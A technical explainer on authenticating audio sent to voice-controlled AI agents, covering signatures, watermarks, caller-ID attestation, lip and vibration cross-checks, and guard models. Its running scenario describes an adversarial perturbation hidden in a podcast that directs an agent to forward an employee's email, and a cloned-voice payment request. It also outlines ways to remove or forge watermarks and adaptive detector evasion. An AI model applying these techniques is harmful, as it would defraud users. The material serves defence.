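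The app puts the hash in an assertion, which is a statement about the file. Other assertions can record which software made the file and any later edits. The app then lists a hash of every assertion in a single claim and signs the claim, according to imgkey, a website that explains the standard. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the app can store inside a WAV file. Adding the manifest would change the hash of the file, so the hash calculation skips the bytes that the manifest occupies.

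Signing requires two keys: a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may use. A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how they fit together. Suppose the public key is the pair 7 and 77, the private key is 43, and the hash of the claim is 9. The app raises 9 to the power of 43, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder, which is the signature. The agent then raises the signature to the power of 7 and again keeps the remainder:

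9⁴³ mod 77 = 58

58⁷ mod 77 = 9

The agent gets 9, which matches the hash. If someone had changed the claim so that its hash was 10, the two numbers would differ. Anyone can work out this private key by splitting 77 into 7 × 11, so real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

To verify a file, the agent finds the current manifest and its claim. It checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate, then checks the assertions and any earlier recordings that went into the file. Finally, it recomputes the file's hash. The table shows where this process would detect different kinds of tampering.

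| What the attacker does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the audio | Hash of the file |
| Changes the record of edits | Hash of that assertion |
| Changes the claim | Signature |
| Makes a new manifest and signs it with another key | Whether the operator trusts the signer |
| Deletes the manifest | None, because the file is now an ordinary unsigned recording |

An attacker can also produce a valid signature with their own key, so the operator has to decide whose keys to accept. *Content Credentials* includes a trust model for this, and a separate Trust List names acceptable signers. *Identity Assertion* (2024), from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which writes additions to the standard, explains that the signer is usually the vendor of the software or hardware that made the claim. A valid signature may therefore show only that a certain app produced the file.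 CAWG's addition lets a named person prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the recording. For a voice agent, the company could also register the public key of the manager's own phone.

### What breaks a signature

If someone raises a single sample by 1, no listener will hear the difference, but the hash will no longer match. The mismatch exposes the perturbation in recording B if the podcast's publisher signed the original clip. Most ordinary handling, such as trimming a silence or saving the clip as an MP3, also breaks the match unless the editing software signs a new manifest that records the change and lists the original as an ingredient.

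Many websites and messaging apps also discard metadata when they convert an upload, as does the agent when it re-encodes files for safety. Suppose the manager's WAV file is 396,044 bytes long, including a 12,000-byte chunk that holds the manifest. Conversion removes that chunk, leaving 384,044 bytes. Keeping a separate copy of the manifest may not help, because conversion also changes the RIFF size at the start of the file from 396,036 to 384,036. If the hash covers that field, it will no longer match, even though all 192,000 samples are the same.

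The agent therefore has to check the signature before it converts the file. The program that reads the manifest processes an untrusted file, so it belongs in the same sandbox as the decoder. Any rule that rejects unknown chunks needs an exception for the manifest. After the check, the agent can store the signer's name, the time and the hash alongside the converted samples.

C2PA also allows software to store manifests in a repository outside the file. If a website strips the metadata, a soft binding, such as a watermark or a fingerprint of the sound, can then be used to find the right manifest. Because a soft binding tolerates moderate changes, a match shows only that the recording resembles the one the manifest describes. An attacker could have replaced a word or added a perturbation, so the operator would have to compare the recording with the original to rule this out.

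Copying a signed file copies its signature too, so every check in the table succeeds when a stranger resends the manager's message. The agent can stop this by keeping a list of the hashes of messages it has already acted on and by refusing messages with old timestamps.

### Signing in the microphone or phone

A recording app signs whatever sound the operating system gives it, so an attacker who controls the phone can have the app sign a cloned voice from a file. A manufacturer can prevent this by building the phone to sign the samples as they leave the microphone's converter, using a private key held in a secure chip.

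A phone that signs its recordings will record any sound that reaches its microphone, so an attacker can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to it and get a recording with a valid signature, the correct time and no edits. The manifest is accurate, since the phone did record that sound at that time, but the phone can't verify that the sound came from a person.

How much this matters depends on which phones the operator trusts. If the agent accepts a signature from any phone by a large manufacturer, the attacker can buy one. If it accepts only the manager's phone, the attacker needs that phone as well as a voice clone, which is much harder for a stranger in another country. A replay detector could provide further evidence, and it might work better than usual here because developers could train it on the one microphone model named in the manifest.

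Signed capture also works only for recordings sent as files. During an ordinary phone call, the network re-encodes the sound, and the voicemail system creates the file at the other end. That system could sign the file, but the signature would authenticate only the sound the system received.

### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is a signal embedded in the sound itself, so it can survive when metadata doesn't. In one classic method, the software generates a secret pattern w of random +1s and −1s, one for each sample, and adds a faint copy of it to the recording:

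y = x + αw

Here x is the original recording and α is the strength of the mark. To detect the mark, software that knows w multiplies each sample of y by the matching value in the pattern and takes the average:

c = (1/N) × Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/N) × Σ xᵢwᵢ

The last term is usually close to zero, because the pattern is unrelated to the speech and its pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. Its typical size is the RMS of the speech divided by √N. For a 12-second voicemail with an RMS of 1,638, that is 1,638 ÷ √192,000 ≈ 3.7. A mark with a strength of 30 therefore stands out clearly, even though it is about 35 decibels quieter than the speech.

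The operator must still choose a detection threshold. If the detector reports a mark whenever c is above 15, which is about four times the typical size of the last term, it will wrongly report a mark in about one of every 30,000 unmarked recordings. Cropping makes detection much harder. Cutting out 95 per cent of the clip leaves only 9,600 samples and raises the typical size of that term to 16.7. Keeping the same false positive rate would then require a threshold of 67, well above the strength of the mark.

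A mark can also carry a payload, a short message such as the identity of the generator. The software might divide the clip into 16 parts and add the pattern to a part for a 1 or subtract it for a 0. Sixteen bits are enough for 65,536 identities. But each part has only 12,000 samples, so at the same strength the detector would misread about 2 per cent of the bits, and it would read all 16 correctly only about 70 per cent of the time. The designer can reduce these errors by making the mark louder, which people may hear, or by shortening the message.

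Most recent watermarking methods train two neural networks together, one to embed the watermark and one to detect it. *P2Mark* (2025) notes that developers usually simulate distortions such as noise and compression during this training, but that these simulations can't cover everything that happens to a recording in practice. Its method builds the watermark into the speech generator's parameters, so there is no separate watermarking step for a user to switch off.

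### How well watermarks survive

Many watermarks survive everyday processing, but researchers have found none that survives everything. *SoK* (2025), a review of audio watermarking, found that four methods did well after MP3 compression, resampling and added noise, which it attributes partly to the distortions simulated in training. The most resilient method, Timbre, kept an accuracy of at least 0.75 after time-stretching, noise and MP3 compression, but failed when the pitch changed. Pitch shifts, time-stretching and cutting were among the most damaging changes across all the methods. This makes sense for the simple method above, because its detector has to line up its pattern with the recording sample by sample.

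Results for the same method can vary widely between studies. AudioSeal was one of the four successful methods in the review, but *P2Mark* found that it performed poorly after white noise and AAC compression. AudioSeal scored 0.63 after AAC, while the other methods stayed at 1.00. The noise may have been louder in one study than in the other. An operator would need to test a watermark with the codecs and noise levels its recordings are exposed to.

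*CRAW* (2026) compared six methods after removing 95 per cent of each clip and, separately, after resampling. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

| Method | Front crop | Middle crop | Back crop | Resampled to 8,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 1.000 |
| AudioSeal | 0.101 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Timbre | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
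| WMCodec | 0.308 | 0.163 | 0.296 | 0.738 |
| AWARE | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.997 |
| The researchers' own | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

If AudioSeal made no false alarms, its score of 0.101 means it found about 5 per cent of the marks. Three of the methods lost nearly all their marks after at least one kind of cropping. Resampling to the rate of an older telephone system did little harm to any method except WMCodec. A voicemail system is unlikely to remove 95 per cent of a message, so the resampling results are more relevant to the employee's agent.

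Neural codecs are a more serious problem for watermarks. They reduce speech to tokens and generate a new waveform from them, which can leave out detail that isn't needed to reproduce the speech. Some watermarks are encoded in the generator's choice of tokens, but *MARC* (2026) explains that a codec can disturb these too, by substituting tokens and shifting their alignment. *LambdaMark* (2026) found that after compression with the neural codec Encodec, the detection accuracy of every existing method tested fell to around 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing if half the clips had marks. None of these methods survived every deliberate attempt to remove the mark either. *LambdaMark* reports better results for its own method, which ties the mark to the meaning of the speech, but outside researchers have had little time to attack it.

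Playing a marked recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again combines several of these changes. The room adds echo and noise, and the two devices' clocks never run at exactly the same speed. If the speeds differ by 50 parts per million, a 12-second clip drifts by about 10 samples, enough to defeat the simple detector above. More sophisticated methods can search for the right alignment, but this takes more computation.

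An attacker may also want to forge a watermark by adding it to a recording that shouldn't have one. If a company uses the same pattern in every recording, an attacker can estimate it by averaging 10,000 of them. The speech mostly cancels out, leaving an RMS of about 16, while the pattern keeps its strength of 30. The attacker can then add the pattern to a voice clone or subtract it from a marked recording.

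Newer attacks may need far fewer examples. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on image watermarks that needed only one marked image. The detector classified forged images as marked almost every time, with an area under the curve of nearly 1.0 for separating the forgeries from unmarked images. This figure doesn't carry over directly to audio, but a company that relies on an audio watermark as proof should test it against forgery as well as removal.

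### Marks on generated and genuine speech

Developers of speech generators can mark everything their software produces. If the employee's agent finds such a mark in a voicemail, it has good evidence that software made the voice. A missing mark is almost no evidence that the voice is real, because the attacker may have used a generator that adds no mark or removed the mark afterwards.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 real voicemails and 10 clones, and the agent detects a mark in three of the clones. Among the remaining messages, one in 1,430 is a clone, compared with one in 1,001 before the check. The lack of a detected mark therefore makes a message only slightly less suspicious.

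A recording device could add a mark to genuine speech to show that it captured the sound. Detecting the mark would then be evidence that the recording was genuine, so an attacker would try to forge the mark rather than remove it. The absence of a mark is informative only if nearly all genuine recordings have one. This isn't true of voicemail in general, but a company could arrange it for a small group, for example by requiring managers to approve payments through a signing app. An unsigned voice request for payment would then be a reason to stop and check, although the manager might have forgotten to use the app.

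### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so software can identify it as artificial. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Fishley (2026), in *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content*, notes an exception for tools that assist with editing or don't substantially alter the input. An app that removes background noise from the manager's real voice might qualify.

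Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they have done so, but someone committing fraud will ignore this duty. The definition of a deepfake covers audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic, which describes recording C well.

The EU AI Act's duties to mark synthetic content and to disclose deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives providers of generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). The extension doesn't cover deepfake disclosure. According to the law firm Cobalt, providers also don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August. Unmarked synthetic speech from honest users will therefore remain common for some time.

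The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in its final version on 10 June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to meet these duties. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, reports that providers who sign the code agree to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when their systems transform someone else's content. The code doesn't name a metadata technology, but IPTC believes that only C2PA fits the description.

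Two layers are necessary because, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes, no single technique is currently enough for audio. IPTC argues that no existing solution is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once, and the robustness studies support this view. The code also has limited legal force. The Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, but the July regulation states that such codes don't create a presumption of conformity.

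Providers who sign the code must offer the public a free way to detect their marks. For now, an operator would have to query each provider separately, which is slow and may mean sending private voicemails to many companies. Using many detectors also increases false alarms. If 50 independent detectors each wrongly flag one real recording in 1,000, together they will flag about 5 per cent of real recordings (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The code requires an interoperable solution by 2 February 2027, such as a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector.

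### Authenticating the caller's number

Phone companies can vouch for a call even when the audio is unsigned. In the United States they use STIR/SHAKEN, a framework that verifies that the caller ID sent with a call matches the caller's number, according to the country's communications regulator, the FCC (2023). The company that puts the call on the network signs a short message containing the caller's number, the number called, the time and an attestation level. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

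The three levels differ in how much the signing company knows, as Evans, in *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls*, sets out:

| Level | What the signing company has established |
|---|---|
| A, full | It has authenticated the caller, who is authorised to use the number |
| B, partial | It has authenticated where the call originated, but not the right to use the number |
| C, gateway | It knows where it received the call from, but can't authenticate the source |

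Smart Carrier's *STIR/SHAKEN Attestation Level* (2021) lists three conditions for level A. The company must have put the call on its internet-based voice network, have a direct relationship with a customer it can identify, and have verified that customer's association with the number. Bird's *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?* adds that each company chooses how it decides who may use a number. A careless company could therefore give level A too easily. American rules make the responsible company easier to identify, because the FCC requires each provider that must authenticate calls to decide the levels itself and sign with its own certificate.

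A STIR/SHAKEN signature covers only details of the call, so it would be equally valid for a greeting, a cloned voice or a recording played down the line. A C2PA signature, by contrast, covers a hash of the audio. An attacker who calls from an ordinary account can get level A for their own number. Level A proves more if the agent compares the number with the manager's number in a staff directory, but someone who has stolen the manager's phone or taken over the account would still pass.

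In 2023 the FCC considered the STIR/SHAKEN framework effective as designed, but said its success depended on broad use by phone companies. In 2024 the FCC cited figures showing that automated calls fell by nearly 10 per cent in the first half of that year. Americans still received just over 4.1 billion in June. STIR/SHAKEN addresses false numbers, so it does little about nuisance callers who have the right to use the number displayed. Calls can also lose their signatures when they cross older equipment, so an unsigned call may be legitimate.

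### Signatures on the voicemails and the podcast

The attacker made C with an internet calling service, and the manager left D over an ordinary phone line, so neither file carries a signature from the manager's phone, and a missing signature can't distinguish them. The attestation level could even make C look more trustworthy than D, if the attacker legitimately rents the number used for C and D's call lost its signature on the way. If the voicemail system gives the agent both the number and the attestation level, the agent can see that C didn't come from the manager's usual phone, unless the attacker falsified the number.

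If the manager had sent D as a file from a registered signing phone, its valid signature would distinguish it from C. The signature would be stronger evidence than any of the voice detectors could give, and background noise on the railway platform wouldn't affect it. It still wouldn't settle whether the agent should pay, and a signed recording can contain a false statement.

Recording B could also have a valid signature. If the attacker altered the clip after the publisher signed it, the hash would reveal the change unless the attacker deleted the manifest. But podcasts often include advertisements and guest interviews that other people supply. If one of these already contained the perturbation when the publisher signed the episode, the hash would match the altered samples. The agent could verify the publisher's signature and then follow the hidden instruction to forward the employee's email.

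## Comparing the audio with video, motion and other sensors

An operator can check a signature only if somebody signed the recording. If nobody did, the operator may still be able to compare the sound with an independent record of the same event, such as video of the speaker's face or the vibration of the speaker's chest. Agreement between the two is called cross-modal consistency. An attacker who controls one channel may not control the other. For example, a stranger who plays a clone of the manager's voice into a microphone doesn't make the manager's throat vibrate.

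Suppose a cloned voice gets past a voice detector half the time, and a mismatch between sound and vibration goes unnoticed one time in 20. If these failures are independent, one attack in 40 succeeds. The failures are probably not independent if the attacker supplies both the sound and the vibration recordings, because the attacker can adjust each to fit the other.

### Speech and lip movement

Lips close for sounds such as "p" and "m" and open for vowels, so a neural network can learn which movements go with which sounds. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, describe how one such network, SyncNet, compares them. It turns each five-frame window of video, about a fifth of a second, into an embedding. Software then measures the distance between that embedding and those of the sound up to one second earlier or later. The offset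 with the smallest distance is the estimated delay between sound and picture, and the confidence score shows how clearly that offset stands out:

confidence = median distance − smallest distance

In a genuine video, the smallest distance might be 6 and the median 13, which gives a confidence of 7. If someone has replaced the speech, no offset fits well, so the smallest distance might be 11 and the confidence only 2. A threshold of 4 would separate these two videos. If a call delays the sound by a fifth of a second, the offset is five frames, but the confidence should stay high.

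Other detectors compare every moment of the sound with every moment of the picture and arrange the similarities in a grid. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) shows that authentic video produces a continuous diagonal of high values, while in crude fakes the high values lie far from the diagonal.

*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this still works when the forger also regenerates the lips. The detector, C-MIND, matches sound to mouth movement in two-second clips and gives a classifier the product and the difference of the two embeddings at each step. The main test had 320 real and 1,280 fake videos, and another 627 fakes came from Video-Retalking, a program absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage that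 each method classified correctly.

| Kind of video | C-MIND | SyncNet | Ten human viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.1 | 25.6 | 91.6 |
| Speech replaced, lips unchanged | 95.8 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Speech replaced, lips regenerated by Wav2Lip | 94.2 | 79.7 | 36.1 |
| Speech replaced, lips regenerated by Video-Retalking | 82.8 | 80.2 | Not tested |

SyncNet detected 80 per cent of the fakes but also flagged 74 per cent of the real videos, so it barely distinguished real from fake at the chosen threshold. Zong and colleagues ran this comparison, and SyncNet's developers might have configured SyncNet better. Software is useful here because the viewers accepted nearly two-thirds of the Wav2Lip fakes as real.

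The detector needed the step-by-step comparison. When a version summarised each channel over the whole clip before comparing them, its average accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Zong and colleagues did not test compressed video or noisy sound, both of which are common in calls.

C-MIND also correctly classified 278 of 280 clips from FakeAVCeleb, an older collection, after training on other clips from it. However, *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that clips with fake audio in that collection begin with a short silence, which trained detectors learn to use as a shortcut.

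### When the forger generates both channels

In a broader test, *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 consenting people in five languages on their own webcams, then made about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video generators and four voice-cloning programs. SpeechForensics, which looks for poor synchrony and was trained only on real videos, did best among the detectors they tried, with an area under the curve of 0.80. The table gives its results for generators they ran with both kinds of speech.

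| Video generator | With cloned speech | With genuine speech |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AvatarForcing | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| MuseTalk | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| LatentSync | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| KeySync | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The detector did no better than guessing when video from the last two generators was paired with genuine speech. An attacker could exploit this by generating a video to go with a real recording of the manager. The voice would pass a speaker verifier and a synthetic-speech detector, and the lips would move at the right times.

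Segna and colleagues also asked 51 people to rate 1,036 of the videos. The raters accepted 88 per cent of the real videos and 63 per cent of the KeySync fakes with genuine speech, although the second figure comes from only 30 clips. Detectors trained on BabelFake itself do much better, just as voice detectors do on generators included in their training data. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) argues that checking whether lip movements match the sound brings diminishing returns, because newer generators match them closely.

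Comparing audio with video can also reveal an adversarial perturbation. Ma and colleagues altered both the sound and the video in attacks on two systems that recognise speech from sound and lip movement together, then used SyncNet's confidence score to detect the changes. The area under the curve ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. The smallest perturbations were generally the hardest to detect, but many of them also failed as attacks. The attacks were not designed to keep the confidence score high. An attacker could do this by including the score when calculating the perturbation, as adaptive attackers have done with other detectors.

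### Microphone and body vibration

Video that arrives in the same file as the audio comes from the same sender, but a sensor on the user's body is much harder for a stranger to control. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes an early design called VAuth, which puts an accelerometer (a chip that measures movement) in glasses, an earbud or a necklace. When the user speaks, the chip picks up vibrations through the skin, and software compares them with the sound at the assistant's microphone.

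The software first filters out slow movements such as walking and converts both signals to 8,000 samples a second. It then lines them up and silences the microphone signal wherever the body wasn't vibrating. This step alone blocks most commands that arrive while the user is quiet. Next, the software divides the rest into segments and discards any that are too short for speech, have a pitch outside the human range or differ too much in pitch between the two signals. Finally, it measures how similar the remaining segments are, using the normalised cross-correlation:

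h(t) = Σ f(n) × g(n + t) ÷ √(Σ f(n)² × Σ g(n)²)

Here f is the vibration, g is the sound and t is the shift between them. The software takes the largest absolute value of h across all shifts, which is 1 for signals of identical shape.

Suppose a very short vibration segment is (1, −2, 2, −1) and the microphone recorded (2, −3, 4, −2). With no shift, the products add up to 18 and the sums of squares are 10 and 33, so h is 18 ÷ √330, or about 0.99. If the microphone had recorded (2, 2, −2, −2) instead, the largest absolute value of h at any shift would be 4 ÷ √160, or about 0.32. A threshold of 0.4, the value in VAuth's evaluation, would keep the segment in the first case and discard it in the second. The description of the algorithm gives a threshold of 0.25, which would keep the segment in both cases. A classifier then makes the final decision on the segments that are kept.

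Eighteen people tested VAuth with 30 commands each, wearing the sensor in all three positions, while standing still and while jogging. When people stood still, the software correctly matched more than 97 per cent of commands on average, so a user would occasionally have to repeat one. It wrongly matched different commands from the same person 0.09 per cent of the time. Two people had more trouble with the necklace because they spoke quietly.

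An attacker could try to shake the sensor with loud sound. At the highest volume tested, the accelerometer detected nothing from a loudspeaker more than 30 centimetres away. To imitate commands disguised as noise, the researchers also rebuilt each user's commands from the features that speech recognisers use. In 99 per cent of 3,240 comparisons, the rebuilt command did not match the vibration of the original speech.

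VAuth needs a special chip, whereas *WearID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses the motion sensors in two ordinary smartwatches. These sensors take only 100 or 200 measurements a second, so most speech frequencies are too high for them to record correctly. For example, a tone at 730 hertz appears at 70 hertz when a sensor takes 200 measurements a second. WearID calculates where the microphone's frequencies would appear in the watch's data and correlates the two patterns.

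Ten people provided most of the 1,000 samples, holding the watch near their mouth and speaking to a device a metre away. WearID accepted at least 99.6 per cent of their commands without accepting any from people who weren't wearing the watch. It did less well when an attacker played the owner's voice to the device while the owner was talking elsewhere. With one of the watches, a threshold that let through 10 per cent of these attacks accepted only 91 to 93 per cent of the owner's commands. This is weaker than the 97 per cent detection rate for fake commands given in the abstract, but the test was harder than most real attacks, during which the owner would often be silent.

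The watches also didn't respond to ultrasound between 15,000 and 25,000 hertz played from 25 centimetres away, although the microphone did. A "silent" command would therefore appear in the recording without a matching vibration, even on phones whose microphones leave too little residue for a signal check to detect.

### Several microphones

The timing differences that help a smart speaker detect replays also show which direction a sound came from. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, sound arriving along the line between them reaches the second about 0.29 milliseconds after the first, which is nearly five samples at 16,000 samples a second. Sound from directly in front reaches both at once. A speaker given the television's position could reject commands from that direction, but it would also reject commands from a person sitting in front of the screen.

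Distance is harder to measure, because a quiet person nearby can be as loud as a distant person who is shouting. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, avoid this problem by looking for differences between a mouth and a loudspeaker. Their system, ArrayID, which *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) dates to 2022, measures how much the sound varies between microphones at each frequency:

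fingerprint = standard deviation of (log y₁, log y₂, …, log y_N)

Here y₁ to y_N are the strengths of one frequency at the N microphones. When the microphones form a circle, the spread of their distances from the speaker stays nearly constant as the speaker moves around the room, so most of the remaining variation comes from the source.

ArrayID classified 99.84 per cent of 32,780 samples correctly. The samples came from 20 people and 14 loudspeakers that were also in its training data. For people it had not trained on, average accuracy fell to 93 per cent, and to 75 per cent for one of them. Background noise reduced accuracy from 98.8 per cent at 45 decibels to 86.3 per cent at 65. An attacker can adjust a recording to hide a loudspeaker's effect from one microphone, but ArrayID caught between 93 and 100 per cent of such recordings, depending on the loudspeaker.

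A device can also send out its own signal. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) tested a phone that emitted a 20,000-hertz tone and recorded its reflections along with the speech. With one microphone, accuracy fell from 90 per cent at 20 centimetres to 42 per cent at a metre. Only one person took part in this test, so it shows little more than that distance matters.

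### The reported situation

An operator may also have information about where the speaker should be. The platform noise in recording D is consistent with a train journey on the manager's calendar, but it is a reason to question the recording if the manager's access card opened an office door two minutes earlier. Software could compare background sounds with the reported place or activity, and the voices in a recording with the list of people in a meeting.

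This evidence is weaker than a match between two signals from the same moment. Offices, cars and hotel rooms often sound alike, and calendars are often wrong. An attacker who has read about the manager's trip can mix platform noise into a voice clone. WearID is a stricter test of who is present, because the manager's watch has to register the same words as the microphone. Location data may also help, but using it means tracking employees.

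### Whether models notice a conflict

Research suggests that language models that accept both sound and video are poor at detecting when the two conflict, so an operator may not be able to use one in place of separate detectors. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, gave VideoLLaMA 2 synchronised sound and video with incompatible content and asked whether they matched. Its answers were close to chance under three alignment set-ups, which changed the proportion of yes and no answers but didn't make the model better at finding conflicts. Another model, InternVideo2, lost 32.3 per cent of its accuracy when the channels conflicted.

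The picture often seems to override the sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that audio understanding degrades severely when the two conflict. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) tested models on videos that lacked the sound of a visible object, and the models reported the sound anyway. Text can have a similar effect on models that take only audio and text, according to *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025). A caption that gives the manager's name might therefore influence a model more than the voice does.

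*VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) includes some better results, in which a model mistook generated videos for real ones without the sound but recognised them as generated with it. These individual cases don't show how often sound helps. VideoLLaMA 2 and InternVideo2 date from 2024, so current models may do better. An operator would still be safer using a separate program to calculate how well the signals agree, because it can report a score before the model interprets anything.

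### False alarms, cost and privacy

Genuine video often fails a check that compares lip movements with the audio. In a dubbed film, the lip movements don't match the soundtrack, and an interpreter's voice doesn't match the face of the person on screen. On a poor connection, the delay between sound and picture can vary from second to second, so shifting the audio by a fixed amount can't correct it. *Toward Generalized Detection of Synthetic Media* (2025) notes that one leading detector depends on synchrony and does badly on videos that are out of sync. The check also can't work when the lips aren't visible because the camera is off or the speaker has turned away or is wearing a mask.

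Errors can be more common for some groups. In BabelFake, SpeechForensics had an area under the curve of 0.81 for white participants and 0.75 for others. Someone who speaks through a synthesiser may not produce matching lip movements or vibrations, so these checks, like spoken tasks, need an alternative.

A wearable costs money, needs charging and works only while its owner wears it. When VAuth's designers surveyed 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, 70 per cent said they would wear at least one of the three versions. However, the designers had described the attacks before asking, and people may not do what they say in a survey. The prototype's battery would last about a week, and matching a command took about a third of a second on average.

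Sensor data can also expose private speech. When Feng and colleagues ran vibration recordings from two people through a commercial speech recogniser, it found a correct word in only three cases. They say a recogniser adapted to such recordings might do better. VAuth limits the risk by sending vibration data to a server only when the user starts the assistant, but it sends the sound as well. A camera that watches people's lips collects far more than a vibration sensor does.

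### From uploaded files to live speech

The uploaded files B, C and D each have one audio channel and nothing to compare it with. They contain no record of how the podcast host's lips or the manager's throat moved during speech. All three checks therefore return no result, which the agent shouldn't count as a pass.

Suppose instead that all three reach the agent through a device with a camera and six microphones in a quiet office. The employee and the manager each wear a vibration sensor registered with the agent. The employee plays B aloud, an attacker plays C through a loudspeaker while the manager is elsewhere, and the manager speaks the words of D in person.

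| Sound | Vibration sensor | Camera | Several microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: podcast played aloud | No match | No matching lips | Probably a loudspeaker |
| C: clone played aloud | No match | No matching lips | Probably a loudspeaker |
| D: manager speaking | Match | Match, if the face is visible | Probably a person |

For B, the sensor helps the agent distinguish the employee's instruction from the podcast, which it couldn't do from the sound alone. When the employee says "summarise this" and then plays the podcast, only the spoken request matches the employee's vibrations, so the agent can treat that part as an instruction and the rest as material to summarise. But the agent still has to process the podcast, and the perturbation could influence the model if it survives the loudspeaker. The separation protects the employee's email only if other software refuses any action that the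 employee didn't request in the matched speech.

The sensor stops C, because the cloned voice doesn't match anything the manager's body is doing. A camera would stop this version too, but the attacker could make a video call instead, with a generated face and lips. The attacker would then supply both the sound and the picture, so detection would depend on the quality of the generator. The agent could still refuse the request, because no data from the manager's sensor would match the speech.

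D passes all three checks, which is good evidence that the manager said those words in that room. Like a valid signature, this doesn't show whether the agent should pay.

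## Checking the request: guard models, confirmation and limits on action

A valid signature or a matching vibration can show that the manager asked for a payment, but the operator still has to decide whether the agent may make it. The operator can use software to block requests that look harmful or suspicious, or can limit what the agent does with any request from a recording. For the employee's agent, limits offer better protection because they work even when nobody recognises the attack.

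### Moderating a transcript

The simplest check reuses filters made for text. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, then a guard model (a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs) estimates the probability that the transcript breaks a policy. If the probability is above a threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal without sending the recording to the main model.

Most guard models look for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, and a request to pay an invoice to a new account contains none. A guard strict enough to block the request in C would also block the one in D, because the two transcripts are identical.

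A transcript also leaves out screams, the sound of someone handling a weapon, a child's voice and imitations of public figures, all of which *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists. Sometimes the danger is in the combination of voice and words, as when a child's voice speaks sexual content. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds whispering and signs of stress to the list. It also points out that the recogniser's mistakes are passed on to the guard, which may then approve a transfer of 100 when the caller said 1,000.

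Overlapping speakers cause another problem, because a basic transcript is a single sequence of words with no names attached. If the employee tells a colleague "yes, send it" while a podcast is playing, those words may appear in the transcript as an answer to a question from the podcast. The recogniser may also leave out the quieter voice.

The recogniser and the main model can also interpret the same sound differently. If the perturbation in recording B affects only the main model, the recogniser will transcribe the podcast's ordinary words, and the guard will accept them. The main model could then follow an instruction that isn't in the transcript.

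Tests of ten audio-language models by Feng and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of mismatch. They varied the audio signal, for example by changing its speed or adding noise. In a check of 160 altered clips, Whisper's average word error rate was only 1.9 per cent, yet trying 20 versions of each request raised the attack success rate from 7.1 to 22.3 per cent. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating an unchanged clip should have produced the same reply every time. Most of the increase must therefore come from the altered sound.

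That result also shows an advantage of checking transcripts. The alterations hardly changed the words, so a text filter that recognised the original request would probably recognise the altered versions too.

An operator can avoid the mismatch with a cascade, in which the guard and the main model both read the transcript. The attacker in B then has to make the recogniser write the hidden instruction into the transcript, where a filter can look for it. With only the transcript, the main model can still summarise a podcast, but it can't identify a piece of music.

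### Guards that process the audio

VoiceSHIELD-Small, or VoiceShield, is a guard model from the company Emvo that classifies speech without waiting for a transcript. It uses the encoder from Whisper, which converts 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors, or lists of numbers. VoiceShield averages these vectors:

h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₅₀₀) ÷ 1,500

A small classifier then turns the average, h, into a probability that the recording is malicious. Whisper can produce a transcript at the same time. Classification takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

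In the developers' own test, VoiceShield caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones. The conditions were easy. Actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio. The safe clips included requests such as setting a timer, and the malicious ones included orders to ignore all previous instructions. Four of the seven malicious clips that VoiceShield missed had significant background noise. The safe clip it wrongly flagged had a speaker with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well the guard works on audio from telephones or poor microphones.

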